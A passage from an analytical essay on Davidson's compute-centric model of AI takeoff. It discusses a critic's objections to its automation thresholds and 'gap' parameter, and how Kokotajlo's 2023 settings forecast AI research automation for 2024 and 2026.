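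The critic claimed only that the choice of thresholds should be visible, not that the new ones were right. Davidson had picked his thresholds partly for convenience, but he expected the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. In the code, the first distance is less than half the second. When the critic adjusted the new version to match Davidson's expectation, full automation came a little over two years sooner.

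A second objection is to the claim that slower takeoff means earlier full automation. The claim holds in the model when the user changes only the gap, but whatever widens the gap in reality may have other effects. If the harder tasks are difficult to automate because organisations struggle to fit AI into their work, the same difficulty could make it harder for AI to substitute for human researchers and make expensive AI systems unprofitable to run. When the critic entered a gap of 7 OOMs, made AI and human researchers poorer substitutes for each other, and stopped developers from using extra computing at run time to make up for less training, takeoff became slower and full automation came later.

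Davidson's trade-off of two years for three is therefore a reasonable guide only if whatever widens the gap doesn't affect the rest of AI research. That might be true if a few tasks require long-horizon training, but not if AI is difficult to use in many areas.

### Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024 and 2026

In an early example, Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the requirement and narrowed the gap together when Davidson released the draft in 2023. He entered a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which had been his median in 2021, when he wrote a story about the coming years. He cut the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 because he thought a smaller requirement probably meant a smaller gap. He also doubled the returns to software research, so that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubled algorithmic efficiency 2.5 times instead of 1.25, because he thought the higher figure fitted the evidence better.

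His requirement is 6.5 OOMs below Davidson's and his gap is 2 OOMs narrower, a slope of 0.31. If he had kept the gap at 4 OOMs, the 20% requirement would have been 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only ten times the largest training run of 2022. Under the code's thresholds, AI in 2022 would then have been able to do about 9% of cognitive tasks, whereas Davidson put the true figure below 1%. With a gap of 2 OOMs, the first tasks need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is consistent with Davidson's estimate for 2022.

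With these settings, AI could automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028. The 2024 figure looks about right, since a 2025 update of Davidson's model assumed that late-2024 systems could automate between 1% and 10% of such tasks, with a central guess of 2.5%.

The 2026 figure has also held up well. METR's simpler model assumed that AI could automate 25–50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. If automated tasks take no time, automating 32% of the work makes researchers about 1.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo's estimate of the speedup for software engineers at the leading companies in mid-2026 was about 2 times, which corresponds to automating 50% of their work, so the run may have been slightly too slow for programming. Davidson's main simulations did much worse, with a median date of late 2036 for AI that could automate even 20% of AI research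 tasks.

This success supports Kokotajlo's combination of settings, but it is weak evidence for the narrower gap because he changed three inputs at once. A higher requirement with faster software progress might have produced similar figures for both years. The estimates he matched are also rough judgements about the share of research that AI could do, and they come from people who follow the same debates.

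His settings look less successful for the economy as a whole. Under them, automating 20% of all cognitive tasks requires 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The frontier has probably passed that level, yet released AI could probably still automate less than 20% of those tasks in late 2026. The conflict may come partly from units, because the results page measures requirements against the algorithms of 2022 rather than 2020. If efficiency doubled each year in between, a frontier of 10²⁸ becomes 2.5 × 10²⁷, just below his threshold. If the conflict is real, either the automation of AI research is further ahead of that of other work than his run assumed, or the 20% requirement is higher than 3 × 10²⁷. In the second case, keeping his full requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ would narrow the gap again, to less than 2 OOMs.
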